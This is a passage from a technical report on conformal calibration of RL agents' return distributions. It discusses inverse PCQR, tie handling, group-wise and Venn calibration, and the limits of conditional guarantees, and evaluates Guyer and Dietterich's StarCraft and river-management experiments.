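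3. These $n+1$ equally likely values are the midpoints of $n+1$ equal cells that fill the range from 0 to 1. The probability of a value at or below $\beta$ climbs by one cell's width at each midpoint, from half a cell below $\beta$ to half a cell above it, and it is never further from $\beta$ than that.

With nine calibration episodes, the possible values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each with probability 0.1. The probability of a value of at most 0.25 is therefore 0.3, which exceeds 0.25 by 0.05, the largest error the theorem allows. With 2,500 episodes, the error is at most 0.0002. The term $1/(2n+2)$ in the definition puts each of the ten values at the midpoint of one of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1. Without this term, the values would run from 0 to 0.9, and the error could reach 0.1, always in the same direction.

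The theorem's guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new episodes, and it applies to the calibrated CDF evaluated at the outcome that occurs. It therefore does not establish that 0.60 is the right probability for a particular target.

### Conformal predictive systems

In 1932 the statistician Harold Jeffreys argued that a third measurement falls between the first two with probability one third, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. *Conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, 2020) describes how Dempster and Hill later extended this to $n$ measurements, where the next one is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ gaps they leave. Because their procedure uses only past outcomes, it would give the same forecast for a battle of twenty units against five as for an even fight.

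Vovk, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric Predictive Distributions Based on Conformal Prediction*, brought in the information about each case by applying the argument to scores. They called the result a conformal predictive system. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, define a version with a separate calibration set. Let $A(x,y)$ be a score that depends only on the training set, $A_i$ its value for calibration episode $i$, and $\tau$ a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The predicted CDF at $y$ is

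$$Q(y, \tau) = \frac{\#\{i : A_i < A(x,y)\} + \tau\,\#\{i : A_i = A(x,y)\} + \tau}{n+1}.$$

In a predictive system, $Q$ must behave like a CDF, rising from 0 to 1 as $y$ grows, apart from a small slack due to $\tau$, and its value at the outcome that occurs must be exactly uniform. The uniformity holds automatically for independent episodes from one distribution. For $Q$ to behave like a CDF, the score must never decrease as $y$ grows, and it must cover the same range of values in every state. PCQR's score, the distance of the rank from one half, falls and then rises, so it can produce intervals but not a CDF. *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) makes the same distinction for prediction errors, allowing the signed error $y - \hat y$ as a score but not the absolute error.

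The number $\tau$ appears in two terms of the formula, and in the middle one it breaks ties. The last term is needed even without ties, because a count alone has only $n+1$ possible values and cannot be uniform. If there are no ties and we fix $\tau$ at one half, $Q$ becomes $F^{cal}$. Fixing $\tau$ introduces the small error in Theorem 2, but the agent then gets the same CDF each time it repeats the calculation. The choice doesn't affect the probability of a target, because the last term cancels when the agent subtracts the CDF at one end of the target from the CDF at the other, using the same $\tau$.

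Setting $\tau$ to 0 and to 1 gives the lower and upper edges of a band of width $1/(n+1)$. The bound $p^-$ is the lower edge at $y^+$ minus the upper edge at $y^-$, and $p^+$ is the upper edge at $y^+$ minus the lower edge at $y^-$. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* that such a band always contains a calibrated CDF. The agent cannot compute that CDF in advance, because doing so requires adding the new outcome to the calibration set.

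The width of this band depends only on $n$. The gap between $p^-$ and $p^+$ is therefore just as narrow in a state unlike any in the training data as in a familiar one, so it does not show how well the training data cover that state. Allen and colleagues also propose a method based on isotonic regression, which fits the CDFs under the constraint that outcomes tend to increase along some ordering of the states, and its band widens where similar cases are rare.

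### Using the model's CDF as the score

Early predictive systems used the prediction error as the score, sometimes divided by an estimate of its typical size. Every state then gets a distribution of the same shape, shifted and perhaps stretched. The battle in the earlier example ends at −8 or +12 with equal odds. If errors in most other battles cluster around zero, this method puts most of the probability near the mean of 2, even though the battle never ends there.

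*Conformal calibrators* removes this restriction by using the model's CDF as the score, $A(x,y) = \hat F(y \mid x)$. The model provides the shape of the distribution for each state, and calibration changes only the probabilities attached to it. Inverse PCQR is this method evaluated at the two ends of the target, with $\tau$ fixed at one half.

A method based on ranks poses a harder learning problem than CQR. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) points out that such a method has to estimate the full conditional distribution, whereas CQR needs only the two quantiles for a chosen confidence level. An agent with a user-specified target can hardly avoid estimating the full distribution, because the ends of the target can fall anywhere in it.

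Calibration replaces the model's probabilities with counts, and counts are noisy. If $\hat F$ is already the true CDF, calibration can only do harm. *Conformal calibrators* shows that the harm shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. The calibration ranks of a perfect model are independent and uniform, so the share of them inside a range of true probability $p$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

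For $p = 0.75$ this standard deviation is about 0.14 with nine episodes and 0.009 with 2,500, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The nine-rank example is therefore weak evidence against its model. A perfect model would put an average of 6.75 of the nine ranks between 0.15 and 0.90, which is close to the six in the example. The values $p^-$ and $p^+$ are not a confidence interval, because with 2,500 episodes they lie only 0.0004 from the estimate, less than a twentieth of the standard deviation.

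At the other extreme, suppose the model's CDF is the square of the true one in every state. When the true probability of a return of at most $y$ is 0.5, the model gives 0.25. More training episodes will not help if the model keeps making this error. Calibration removes it completely, because squaring does not change the order of numbers between 0 and 1. Squaring the nine ranks in the example gives 0.0016, 0.0121, 0.0361 and so on, and the values at the ends of the target become 0.0225 and 0.81. Two ranks are still below 0.0225 and eight below 0.81, so the calibrated estimate is still 0.60, while the raw estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.79. The same holds for any strictly increasing distortion that is the same in every state.

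Real models are neither perfect nor distorted so uniformly. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal calibration*, a revision of the same paper, tested the method on passenger forecasts for the ferry between Gothenburg and Kiel. They drew random samples of 1,000 past observations and measured the error of the whole predicted distribution, with lower scores being better. The scores with half of each sample set aside for calibration were:

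| Model | Uncalibrated | Calibrated with the CDF as score | Calibrated with the prediction error as score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.1 | 17.4 | 13.8 |
| Neural network | 41.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

Calibration greatly improved the neural network, but using the forest's CDF as the score made the forest worse in all five ways of dividing the sample that Vovk and colleagues tried. The less flexible method gave the best result in both rows. They suggest that its restrictions help to prevent overfitting when the amount of data is moderate. Guyer and Dietterich's models are also forests, although of a kind designed to estimate quantiles, so the result is a reason to compare calibrated and raw probabilities before relying on either.

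How a sample is divided between training and calibration also matters. In experiments on split predictive systems, Vovk and colleagues found that 100 or 200 calibration cases were reasonable for a dataset on wine quality. Using more did not improve the results significantly, and made them worse when too few cases were left for training. One or two hundred cases are enough for a good forecast on average, but an alarm set at 0.99 will always go off with fewer than 199 episodes.

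When several new episodes are judged against the same calibration set, their prediction errors are also dependent. If the set happens to contain few failures, the agent will be too optimistic in all of them. With a random $\tau$, the values of $Q$ at the realized outcomes become independent if each finished episode joins the calibration set before the next one begins. This is harder to do under an autonomy contract, because once a user has intervened after an alarm, nobody knows what return the policy would have earned alone. Adding only the episodes without an alarm would bias the calibration set toward successes.

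### The calculation at step $t$

During an episode, the agent subtracts the reward already earned from the target and applies the algorithm to the reward-to-go. In the earlier example, it evaluates the step-20 model's CDF at −1 and 7.

The calibration ranks at each step depend on neither the target nor the reward earned so far, so the agent can prepare one sorted list per step in advance. For StarCraft, this means 57 lists of 2,500 numbers. Each step of a new episode then takes two evaluations of $\hat F$ and two look-ups, and the user can change the target midway without recalibrating.

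In an MDP, subtracting the earned reward loses no information if the model's inputs include the whole state. Guyer and Dietterich, however, give their models only a subset of the state variables. If an omitted variable is related to the reward earned so far, that reward helps predict future reward, and without it the model's predictions will be too high in some runs and too low in others. Adding the earned reward to the model's inputs would reduce these errors.

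### Discrete and pass/fail returns

Theorem 2 assumes that no two estimated ranks are equal. When returns are whole numbers, ties can make the formula fail completely. Suppose that at some late step in StarCraft, the fighting is over in every calibration battle, so the reward-to-go is 0, and the model correctly puts all its probability on 0. Then $\hat F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at 0, and every calibration outcome has a rank of exactly 1. For a shifted target of −1 to 7, the model's CDF is 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end. No calibration rank is strictly below either value, so both counts are zero, and the agent reports a probability of 0 for an episode that is certain to succeed.

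The tiny noise that Guyer and Dietterich add to the last reward prevents this. It spreads the outcomes over a narrow range around 0, and a forest trained on the noisy data spreads its CDF over the same range, so the ranks spread out between 0 and 1. Almost all of them are then below 1, and the estimate is correctly close to 1. The user has to keep the ends of the target away from possible returns, since otherwise the noise can determine whether an episode counts as a success.

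Pass/fail returns are the extreme case. Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the model predicts success with probability 0.9 in every state. Each failure then has a rank of 0.1 and each success a rank of 1. If 10 of 99 calibration episodes fail, no ranks are below 0.1 and ten are below 1, so the formula gives a success probability of 10/100, which is approximately the failure rate.

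According to *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), random tie-breaking removes the need to assume distinct scores in conformal prediction intervals. The terms with $\tau$ in a predictive system also remove this need, and they keep $Q$ uniform at the realized outcome. However, they do not determine a single probability of reaching a target. In the pass/fail example, $Q$ is $0.10 + 0.90\tau$ at the upper end of the target and $0.11\tau$ at the lower end, so the difference ranges from 0.10 to 0.89 depending on the random draw of $\tau$.

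Randomizing the ranks themselves works better. Allen and colleagues give the standard formula,

$$\hat F(y^{\text{before}}) + V\,\big(\hat F(y) - \hat F(y^{\text{before}})\big),$$

where $\hat F(y^{\text{before}})$ is the value of the CDF just before its jump at $y$, and $V$ is a fresh uniform random number for each episode. In the example, the failures get ranks spread between 0 and 0.1, and the successes get ranks spread between 0.1 and 1. Ten ranks are now below 0.1 and all 99 are below 1. The estimate is 0.89, with bounds of 0.88 and 0.90. The proof of Theorem 2 carries over to randomized ranks, and unlike added noise they leave the returns unchanged.

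Randomization cannot break ties between outcomes outside the range of a forest's weighted training returns, because $\hat F$ has no jump there. If 25 of 2,500 calibration outcomes lie above that range, they all have rank 1, so the lower bound can never exceed 0.9892, and an alarm set at 0.99 would sound in every state.

Outcomes below the range cause the opposite error. Their rank is 0, and if $\hat F(y^-)$ is also 0, the strict count treats them as reaching the target even though some may have missed it. Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2025), in *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems*, define the upper edge of the band by counting the scores at or below the candidate's. Using that count at $y^-$ removes this error and leaves the bound unchanged when there are no ties. It does not prevent the unwanted alarms. Preventing those requires a model that assigns some probability beyond the most extreme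 training returns.

Once the user has fixed a target, every task has a pass/fail outcome, since the return either falls in the target or misses it. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, argues that prediction sets are of little use for noisy binary outcomes, and that we should instead estimate the probability of success given the features. She also proves a lower bound on the length of any confidence interval for that probability that is valid without assumptions about the distribution.

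## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves open

Suppose inverse PCQR outputs a probability of 0.8 that a battle will reach its target. Whether that probability is calibrated depends on which of four properties we mean by "calibrated".

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Uniform ranks | Over all episodes, the calibrated CDF at the return that occurs is uniform between 0 and 1. |
| Correct average | For a fixed target, the estimates average to the share of episodes that reach it. |
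| Correct frequency | Among episodes with an estimate of 0.8, 80% reach the target, and likewise for every other value. |
| Correct in each state | From any particular state, the estimate equals the true probability of reaching the target. |

An estimate that is correct in each state also has the correct frequency, and an estimate with correct frequencies has the correct average. If the whole CDF is correct in each state, the ranks are uniform. None of these implications holds in reverse, and Theorem 2 establishes only that the ranks are uniform, up to a tiny error. Even a badly wrong CDF can satisfy this guarantee, which Guyer and Dietterich call "purely marginal".

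### Uniform ranks with the wrong probabilities

The following example is not in Guyer and Dietterich's paper, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose two kinds of episode, A and B, are equally common, and the return for both is uniform between 0 and 1. The model predicts a uniform return between 0 and 2 for A, and between −1 and 1 for B.

A return of $y$ then has an estimated rank of $y/2$ in A and $(1+y)/2$ in B. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in A and from 0.5 to 1 in B. The pooled ranks are exactly uniform, so calibration leaves them unchanged.

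Now let the target be 0 to 1, which every episode reaches. The model's probability is $0.5 - 0$ in A and $1 - 0.5$ in B, so it is 0.5 in both. Inverse PCQR also gives an estimate near 0.5. In an A episode it counts the calibration ranks between 0 and 0.5, which are the ranks of the calibration episodes of kind A. With 2,500 calibration episodes the estimate will be within about 0.02 of 0.5, and more episodes will bring it closer. An agent with an alarm level of 0.99 would raise an alarm in every episode, even though none of them would fail.

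The model can also overestimate the probability of reaching a target. In A, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a return between 1 and 2, although no return falls in that range.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the pooled ranks. A real model can make such errors if it averages over dissimilar states, because its forecasts are then too low for good starting states and too high for bad ones.

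Vovk (2017), in *Universally consistent predictive distributions*, proved that the average probability forecast by a conformal predictive system need not equal the true probability. In his example, half of cases have an outcome of −1 and half an outcome of 1, and the features reveal which kind a case is. The score for a candidate outcome $y$ is $3y+2$ for the first kind and $y$ for the second, so it rises with $y$, as a predictive system requires. The true probability of an outcome of at most 0 is 1/2, but with one calibration case the average forecast of that probability is 5/8.

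More calibration data make this worse. With $n$ calibration cases, the forecast for the second kind still averages 1/2, but for the first kind it is $(n+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The overall average therefore rises from 5/8 toward 3/4.

### Correct frequencies that tell the user little

A reliability diagram is the usual way to check whether estimates match observed success rates. It groups episodes into bins by their estimates and plots each bin's success rate against its average estimate. If the estimates are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

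A useless model can pass this check. Suppose 80% of battles have easy starts, from which Blue reaches the target 98% of the time, and 20% have hard starts, from which it does so 10% of the time. Overall, the success rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.804.$$

A model that outputs 0.804 for every battle matches the overall success rate exactly, so its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Yet its estimate is about 18 percentage points too low for easy starts and 70 too high for hard ones. The agent would raise an alarm in every battle if the alarm level were 0.9, and in none if it were 0.75.

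A model that reports 0.98 for easy starts and 0.10 for hard ones also gives estimates that match the observed success frequencies. The Brier score distinguishes this model from the constant one. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and the constant model scores 0.158 while the informative one scores 0.034.

Vovk follows the principle of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, which forecasting researchers trace to Murphy and Winkler. A reliability diagram checks only calibration, so in the example, a user who saw only the diagram would have no reason to prefer the better model.

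### Why no method can guarantee the probability in each state

The user would ideally want a guarantee for the agent's current state. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that prediction intervals cannot offer one without assumptions about the data. A 99% guarantee of this kind would require intervals that cover at least 99% of outcomes in each state, whatever the distribution. If the state varies continuously, so that no exact state has positive probability, any method that meets this requirement must return an infinitely long interval at least 99% of the time in almost every state. The proof builds on ideas from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

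In outline, the argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that for some distribution the method often returns finite intervals in some region of states.
2. Shrink the region until it has a probability of, say, one in a million. With probability 99.5%, none of 5,000 past episodes falls inside it.
3. Construct a second distribution that is identical outside the region, but in which the outcomes inside it are spread over a range far wider than the intervals.
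4. The past episodes almost never reveal which of the two distributions is the true one, so the method returns the same finite intervals for both. Under the second distribution these intervals nearly always miss, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same reasoning applies to the probability of reaching a target. If step 3 makes every episode that enters the region fail, a lower bound on the success probability that holds in each state with 99% confidence must be 0 in the region about 99% of the time. Since the data look the same, the bound must also be 0 there about 99% of the time under the original distribution, even if success was certain. Vovk's theorem has a version for outcomes with a few possible labels, such as success and failure. At the 99% level, each label must be in the prediction set at least 99% of the time, so nearly every set would contain both.

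*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several papers with similar results for conditional means and medians. These results are also relevant to a user's target, because the probability of success is the mean of an outcome that is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

States that recur with positive probability are an exception, because the agent can calibrate using only the episodes from the same state. The river's seven edges can start in $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, so 2,500 calibration episodes supply about one for each. StarCraft has only 96 combinations of opening unit counts, with about 26 calibration episodes each. But an alarm level of 0.99 needs at least 199 episodes per state, or about 19,000 in total for StarCraft and 435,000 for the river. Calibrating by state gets easier later in the river task, because many episodes are in the same all-native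 state once the policy has removed the tamarisk and replanted the edges.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method can achieve a weaker goal, correct coverage in every group of states that contains at least a given share of cases, such as 10%. One crude solution is to require much higher coverage overall. If intervals miss at most 0.5% of all outcomes, a group with 10% of the cases has a miss rate of at most 5%, even if all the misses fall in that group. They prove that no method can achieve an essentially shorter expected interval length than this kind of solution. For 99% coverage in every such group, the overall coverage would have to be 99.9%, and a finite interval at that level needs at least 999 calibration episodes.

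The problem comes from requiring coverage in *every* group, including arbitrary collections of unrelated states. Barber and colleagues therefore suggest guaranteeing coverage only for a simpler class of groups, such as sets of states that are close to one another.

### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest approach is to choose a few groups in advance. Vovk's 2012 paper gives the example of a method with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and notes that both can be unhappy with the stated rate. Vovk proves that if the method compares each new case only with calibration cases from the same group, its error rate within each group is at most the stated one. The proof applies the usual ranking argument within each group and needs only exchangeability.

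Calibrating separately for A and B fixes the problem in the earlier example. Suppose there are 1,250 calibration episodes of each kind. In an A episode, all 1,250 ranks from A lie between the model's values at the two ends of the target, so the estimate is 1,250/1,251, or 0.9992. The lower bound is 0.9984, which is above an alarm level of 0.99, so the agent does not raise an alarm.

Separate calibration works there because all episodes within a group have the same kind of error. In general, it only makes the ranks uniform within each group, so the errors of different states in the same group can still cancel. For example, a user who groups battles by the opening number of Blue units could still mix strong and weak Red teams within a group.

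Each group needs at least 199 calibration episodes for an alarm level of 0.99, so 2,500 episodes can support at most 12 groups, and only if the groups are nearly equal in size. Estimates from such small groups would be much noisier than those from the full set.

### Counting successes instead of ranks

For a fixed target, the agent can obtain correct frequencies by counting successes directly. Vovk's 2017 paper describes a method of this kind, the Venn predictor. For pass/fail outcomes it works like this:

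1. Divide the calibration episodes into groups, for instance by the model's raw estimate.
2. Find the new episode's group. Let $m$ be the number of calibration episodes in it, and $k$ the number of those that reached the target.
3. Add the new episode to the group, first as a failure and then as a success, and report both of the resulting success rates, $k/(m+1)$ and $(k+1)/(m+1)$.

One of the two rates corresponds to the outcome that will actually occur. Vovk shows that this rate is exactly calibrated, so when it equals 0.8, the probability of success is 0.8. The proof again requires only exchangeability. The agent cannot tell in advance which rate this is, but the two differ by only $1/(m+1)$.

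In the battle example, suppose 1,960 of 2,000 easy calibration episodes and 50 of 500 hard ones succeeded. The agent would report success probabilities of 0.9795 and 0.9800 for an easy start, and 0.0998 and 0.1018 for a hard one.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the guarantee concerns all episodes that receive the same forecast. Even if the one-in-a-million region from the proof has an unusual success rate, its episodes share a forecast with many ordinary ones and hardly affect the success rate of the whole group. Allen and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasts of entire distributions, using the distribution of outcomes in a group as the forecast for every member. The outcomes of cases with the same forecast then follow that distribution, again up to the small uncertainty from the one unknown outcome. This property, which they call auto-calibration, implies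 correct frequencies for every fixed target at once.

Allen and colleagues also prove that every procedure that is auto-calibrated on its own data amounts to some grouping of the data. The agent must therefore give up the model's detail within each group. If all episodes form a single group, the forecast is auto-calibrated but as uninformative as the constant 0.804. Their isotonic method, which assumes an ordering of the states, keeps more detail. It guarantees correct frequencies for one-sided targets, such as a cap on cost, even if the outcomes do not follow the assumed ordering. Both of their methods outperformed existing conformal predictive systems in case studies on European temperatures and on lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units.

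After step 0, the target for the reward-to-go depends on the reward the agent has already earned, so two episodes in the same group can have different shifted targets. Counting how many calibration episodes reached the user's original target over the whole episode avoids this problem. Unlike inverse PCQR, this requires a new count whenever the user changes the target.

### Guarantees that depend on an accurate model or smooth data

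Results for individual states are possible under additional assumptions. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that if the estimated CDF approaches the true one as the data grow, the coverage of their rank-based intervals approaches the requested level in each state. If the model is misspecified and the estimated CDF approaches something else, only the average guarantee remains.

In their stock market data, coverage depended heavily on the model. The rank-based intervals had steady coverage when the ranks came from quantile regression. With ranks from distribution regression, another way of estimating the CDF, the intervals covered too few returns when volatility was high, even though the calibration procedure was the same.

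Chernozhukov and colleagues also tested coverage on wage data for 29,217 people, each described by 100 features. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from a person's features whether the interval would contain that person's wage. If coverage is correct whatever the person's features, the features should not help the prediction, and the predicted coverage should be about 90% for everyone. The predictions varied less for the rank-based intervals than for CQR, and most for constant-width intervals around a mean prediction. A user could test an agent's estimates the same way, by checking whether the state helps predict the difference between the estimate and the result.

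Vovk's 2017 paper contains a stronger result about what happens as the data grow. For independent cases from any distribution, some predictive systems produce forecasts that approach the true distribution in each state. One of them divides the states into cells and forecasts from past outcomes in the same cell. The cells shrink as cases accumulate, but slowly enough that the number of cases in each keeps rising. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it does not bound the number of cases needed. However many episodes the agent has, some distributions require more.

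To bound the error at a finite number of episodes, *Beyond Marginal Validity* assumes that similar states have similar outcomes. It analyses randomly localized conformal prediction, a method that picks a random point near the new state and calibrates mostly with episodes close to that point. The random choice preserves the average guarantee without any assumption about smoothness. The new result is that, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over calibration sets, the error in coverage is at most a constant times

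$$h^{\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{n\,p_{\min}h^d}} + \frac{\log(4/\eta)}{n\,p_{\min}h^d}$$

for every state within a distance $h$ of the chosen point.

Here $d$ is the number of state variables, $h$ is the size of the neighbourhood, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest density of states in their range. The exponent $\gamma$, at most 1, describes how smoothly the distribution of the scores changes with the state. The first term grows with the neighbourhood, because a larger neighbourhood includes more distant states, which are less similar. The other two terms shrink as the neighbourhood grows, because $n\,p_{\min}h^d$ reflects how many calibration episodes the neighbourhood contains.

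The best compromise gives an error that falls roughly like $n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+d)}$. Even with $\gamma = 1$, halving the error takes about 8 times as many calibration episodes with one state variable, 128 times as many with five and 4,096 times as many with ten. The result also assumes that outcomes are bounded and that the states have a density bounded away from zero. The river's 2,187 discrete states have no density, so the result does not apply to that task.

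Localization matters less for ranks than for other scores, because a perfect model's ranks have the same distribution in every state. For such scores, *Beyond Marginal Validity* replaces the first term with the model's largest error in any state. The best neighbourhood is then as large as possible, which is close to ordinary calibration. Localization helps mainly where $\hat F$ is still inaccurate, but users usually cannot verify a bound on the model's largest error. These results concern the coverage of intervals, so a localized form of inverse PCQR would need its own analysis.

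### Luck in the calibration set

The ordinary conformal guarantee also averages over calibration sets, while a user normally has only one, and an unlucky set affects every later episode.

For PCQR's intervals, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly. Assume that episodes are independent and scores have a continuous distribution. The interval uses the score in position $k$ of the $n$ sorted calibration scores, and its true coverage is the probability that a new score is no larger. Measured on the scale of their own CDF, the scores are $n$ independent uniform numbers. The coverage is the $k$-th smallest of these, and it follows the distribution

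$$\text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k),$$

with mean $k/(n+1)$. Vovk states the same result in terms of binomial probabilities. With 2,500 calibration episodes, it gives:

| Requested coverage | Position $k$ | Distribution of true coverage | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,001 | Beta(2001, 500) | 0.8 points | 78.4% to 81.6% |
| 99% | 2,476 | Beta(2476, 25) | 0.2 points | 98.6% to 99.4% |

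At the 99% level, the spread is smaller in absolute terms but large relative to the miss rate. A user who asks for a 1% miss rate may get anywhere from about 0.65% to 1.4%. With 199 calibration episodes, about one calibration set in eleven would produce a miss rate above 2%.

Guyer and Dietterich's results at the 80% level fit this calculation. Across five random splits of their data, the measured coverage had a standard deviation of 1.07 points in StarCraft and 0.79 points in the river task. The Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and measuring coverage on 5,000 test episodes adds noise of about 0.57 points, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.98 points. Five splits are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so neither measured value is surprising.

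A user who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can choose a later position in the sorted list. With 2,500 episodes, choosing position 2,484 instead of 2,476 gives true coverage of at least 99% for more than 95% of calibration sets. This amounts to requesting 99.3% coverage. Vovk also gives a simpler formula for the margin, but at this sample size it requires adding about 2.4 percentage points to 99%, which would exceed 100%.

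This protection guards against an unlucky calibration set, but it still averages over new episodes. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* notes that this is true of guarantees for a fixed training set in general. In the battle example, the constant estimate of 0.804 would be just as wrong for hard starts even if the calibration set were perfectly representative.

Rules that act during a run have the same two kinds of guarantee. Clarke and Stellato (2026) calibrate a rule that stops an optimization program once its current solution is probably good enough, in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*. Averaged over calibration sets, the rule succeeds with at least the requested probability, such as 95%. For a particular set of $c$ calibration problems, they prove that with high probability the success rate falls short of the requested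 level by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$. With 2,500 problems, $1/\sqrt{c}$ is 2 percentage points. An autonomy contract at 0.99 allows a failure rate of only one percentage point, so this bound is too loose for it unless the constant of proportionality is small.

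## Experiments on simulated battles and river management

Guyer and Dietterich tested PCQR and its inverse on the StarCraft battles and the river task. For each task they simulated 10,000 episodes and split them at random into 2,500 for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They fitted a separate quantile regression forest at every step. They repeated the procedure with five random splits.

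In the experiments, the target interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the test returns, so 80% of the test episodes reach the target, up to rounding. The other 20% include the best returns as well as the worst. A battle that Blue wins by an unusually large margin therefore counts as a miss, and so does a river that the policy clears at unusually low cost. This target works for checking calibration, though few users would choose it.

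### Coverage and calibration error

The forward method, PCQR, produced an 80% interval for each test episode at step 0. For the inverse method, Guyer and Dietterich estimated the probability of reaching the target at every step and measured the expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts $N$ estimates into bins and compares the average estimate $\bar f_k$ in each bin with the share $\bar y_k$ of its episodes that succeeded. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, write it as

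$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\big|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of estimates in bin $k$. Suppose 50 estimates average 0.95 and 46 of those episodes succeed, while another 50 average 0.50 and 30 succeed. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.065.

With 30 bins of equal width, the results were as follows (± is the standard deviation across the five splits):

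| Task | Coverage of 80% intervals at step 0 | ECE, all steps together |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 80.32% ± 1.07 | 0.013 ± 0.0018 |
| River | 79.89% ± 0.79 | 0.004 ± 0.0005 |

The coverage results match the theorem. Guyer and Dietterich do not report how wide the intervals were, so we cannot tell how useful they would have been.

The calibration errors are small, but a forecast of 0.8 for every episode would have had an ECE of zero on this target, like the constant 0.804 in the earlier battle example. In their own experiments, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare the Brier score at each stage of an episode with the score of a constant forecast. On Guyer and Dietterich's target, the constant 0.8 would have a Brier score of 0.16, so a lower score would show that the estimates distinguish good episodes from bad ones. Guyer and Dietterich give no Brier scores, but they plot the estimates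 over time for ten random episodes per task. Many of these estimates reach 0 or 1 by the second-to-last step, when the return is almost known, so the plots are weak evidence about the early steps, when a user could still help.

They also found that the average estimate was close to 0.8 at every step. A constant forecast of 0.8 would pass this test too, but inverse PCQR could have failed it, as it does in the earlier example with episodes of kinds A and B. The forests evidently made no large error of that kind on this target.

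The single ECE for each task combines all steps, which can hide errors at particular steps. If the estimates in some bin are too high at step 3 and too low at step 30, the two errors partly cancel. The combined ECE can therefore never exceed the average of the ECEs at the individual steps. Steps where the outcome is easy to predict also lower the combined ECE. In the river task, most episodes' costs settle in fewer than five steps, so the large majority of the estimates are for episodes that are nearly decided. An ECE of 0.04 in the first five steps and zero in the other 45 would average 0.004. Guyer and Dietterich also plot the ECE at each step and describe it as relatively low.

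Some of the measured error is noise. ECE cannot be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. If 5,000 perfectly calibrated estimates were spread evenly over 30 bins, the ECE at a single step would average about 0.024. Estimates near 0 or 1 contribute less noise.

The bins are also too wide to check an autonomy contract at 0.99. The top bin runs from 0.967 to 1, so it mixes estimates that should trigger an alarm with ones that should not. If episodes with an estimate of 0.98 always succeeded and an equal number with an estimate of 1.00 succeeded 98% of the time, the bin would look perfectly calibrated, but the alarm would go off only in the episodes that always succeeded.

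### Estimates that never settle, and sudden spikes

Some of the plotted estimates stayed at an intermediate value until the last step because Guyer and Dietterich add a tiny random amount to the final reward to break ties.

Suppose the 10th percentile of the StarCraft returns is −6. The noise spreads the returns of battles that end at −6 over a band 0.00001 wide, and the target's lower end falls perhaps 30% of the way up that band. Once the fighting in one of these battles is over, only the noise is still unknown. The return then has a 0.7 probability of being above the target's lower end, so the estimate stays at 0.7 until the episode ends.

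This estimate is correct, but it reflects the noise rather than the battle. Guyer and Dietterich suggest moving both ends of the target outward by 0.00001, which would make all such estimates go to 1, or inward by the same amount, which would make them go to 0. The choice depends on whether a return exactly at the limit should count as a success. The noise may also make the calibration results look better than they should. Its distribution is the same in every episode and easy for a forest to learn, so it adds well-calibrated estimates to the middle bins that required no skill at forecasting battles.

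In the river task, some estimates also jumped late in the episode. By that point the policy has usually removed all the tamarisk, and native trees occupy every edge. Each tree still has a small chance of dying at every step. When one dies, the agent pays to replace it, the return falls slightly, and the cost then stabilizes. This hardly matters in most episodes, but if the return is already close to one end of the target, a single dead tree can decide whether the episode succeeds. An alarm that goes off at the first low estimate would react to such a jump even if the estimate soon recovered.

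### What Guyer and Dietterich did not test

The most important missing comparison is with the uncalibrated forest, which Guyer and Dietterich name as a simple baseline for future work. Without it, we can't tell how much of the low ECE comes from calibration and how much from the forest itself. This type of calibration made a random forest worse in the ferry forecasts described earlier, so it can't be assumed to have helped here.

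Gan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that calibration helps. In two small simulated problems, their conformal intervals covered close to the requested 90% of returns, while intervals taken directly from a distributional reinforcement learning model covered too few. The evidence is indirect because they tested intervals for infinite-horizon returns and their uncalibrated model was not a forest.

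Each task had only one target, which 80% of episodes reached. The autonomy contract is meant for targets that an episode should almost always reach, but the experiments included no such targets. With an average estimate near 0.8, at most 81% of the estimates could be 0.99 or higher, so an alarm level of 0.99 would trigger an alarm at step 0 in at least 19% of episodes. The experiments also included no one-sided targets, such as a cap on the river's cost.

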